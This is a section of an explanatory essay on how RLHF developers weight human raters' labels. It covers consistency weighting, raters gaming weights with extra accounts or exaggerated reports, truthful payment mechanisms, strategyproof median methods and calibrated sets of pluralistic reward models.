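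Weights based on each rater's consistency are safer because they do not compare a person with the majority. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each rater's total loss by a score for how stable their answers are over time and across different wordings and response orders. That total still grows with the number of labels. For example, scoring the ten raters by how often they would repeat a choice would raise the frequent raters' share of the weight from 80% to 84%, even if all ten were equally attentive. To count people equally apart from consistency, a developer also has to divide each rater's total by their label count.

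### Gaming the weights

People who know any weighting rule can use it to gain influence. They can give more labels under label weighting or open more accounts under person weighting. Suppose someone who wants longer responses opens one new account in the ten-rater example and gives a single label. The longer response's win rate rises by 0.03 percentage points under label weighting, but from 48% to 53% under person weighting, which reverses the result.

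Compromises between plutocratic and democratic weighting still reward people for splitting their labels among several accounts. With square-root weights, someone who splits 400 labels evenly among four accounts doubles their influence, from 20 to 40 (4 × 10). Of the rules that range from plutocratic to democratic, only full label weighting does not reward splitting. Requiring a minimum number of labels per account makes cheating more laborious, but it disadvantages honest people who rate only occasionally.

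Raters can also misreport their preferences. Park and colleagues give an example in which raters state probabilities instead of choosing an answer. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one rater gives the first of two answers 60% and all the others give it 20%. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33%. By claiming about 87%, the lone rater can raise it to 60%, however many other raters there are.

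One remedy is to charge raters for their effect on others. The rule picks the result with the smallest total distance from all the raters' stated opinions. If distance is squared, this result is the simple average of those opinions. Each rater then pays the amount by which their participation increased the total distance between the result and the other raters' opinions.

| The lone rater states | Result | Distance from the rater's true 60% | Charge | Total cost to the rater |
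|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 24% | 0.130 | 0.014 | 0.144 |
| 100% | 28% | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.160 |

Exaggerating brings the result closer to what the rater wants, but it raises the rater's charge by more than it reduces the distance. A rater therefore does best by being honest, whatever the others say. This is because the rater's distance plus charge equals everyone's total distance, apart from an amount the rater cannot affect, and the rule already minimises that total when the rater is honest.

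The mechanism has two practical weaknesses. Raters normally expect payment, so Park and colleagues have to imagine a government tax or personalised deductions from pay. The mechanism also assumes that each account belongs to a different person. If the lone rater opens a second account and honestly states 60% from both, the result rises to 27% and the total cost falls to 0.129, so the rater benefits from the fake account.

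*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes similar charges for combining several reward models, as well as older payment schemes that encourage truthful answers when nobody can check them. One such scheme pays people for matching each other, which could lead a rater with unusual taste to hide it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that use no payments. They prove that in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing method by overstating a preference about something that matters to nobody. They also prove that with $k$ raters, any method in which honesty is always best achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility. This is because, by a classic voting theorem, such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between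 two fixed options.

Their own method therefore achieves only near-honesty, and only in a restricted class of problems. It fits a separate reward for each rater, takes the median of each coefficient, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values the data allow. A median resists exaggeration because moving an extreme value further out does not change it. In the ten-rater example, the median is −0.41 however strongly the two frequent raters claim to like long responses. But a sincere strong preference has no more effect than an exaggerated one. If a quarter of raters are at +4 and the rest are at −1, the median is −1, although the average is +0.25.

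### Separate reward models and the default

A statistical office can publish several indices instead of reweighting one, as Hong Kong and the UK do for different household groups. Ley explains that Hong Kong's indices differ only in their weights, while India collects separate prices for four groups. India's annual inflation rates in January 2001 were too far apart for one average to describe all four groups: 3.3% for industrial workers' households, −2.0% for rural households, −1.6% for agricultural labourers' households and 5.8% for urban non-manual workers' households.

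Another option is to train a separate reward model, and a separate language model, for each type of rater. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) shows how to build a set of reward models without knowing who gave which label. Each reward model in the set has a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first response equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

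A fairly small set of reward models can be enough, for the same reason a small poll can be. If a developer drew 25 annotators at random and could use their true rewards, the share of them preferring a response would typically be within 10 percentage points of the share among all annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. They also prove that a developer can drop extreme models without losing much calibration.

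A calibrated set of models need not match real groups of people. If half of annotators prefer the longer response in one pair and half prefer the warmer response in another, two different sets of models could fit both pairs perfectly. In one set, one model scores long, warm answers higher and the other scores short, cold ones higher. In the other set, one model scores long, cold answers higher and the other scores short, warm ones higher.

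Calibration also depends on how the developer measures the share of annotators. In the ten-rater example, the models that prefer the longer response should have 48% of the weight if each person counts equally and 72% if each label counts equally. If the system picks a model at random for each request, those weights determine how often users see each kind of answer. The system could instead show several answers at once, or use the model that best fits a preference the user has stated.

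A product needs a default because new users have no labels from which to infer their type, and others will leave the settings alone. Similarly, according to Ley, policymakers often use a single index to gauge inflation even where several exist. A single default ranks responses for people who disagree, so it needs weights for the same reasons a pooled reward does.

Offering alternatives changes whom the default should serve. If the two frequent raters in the example are users who switch to a version that gives longer answers, only the eight occasional raters still use the default. The longer response then wins 40% of choices under both label and person weighting, so the developer no longer has to choose between them. If instead one frequent rater switches and the other never opens the settings, the longer response wins 67% under label weighting but 44% under person weighting, and the developer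 still has to choose.
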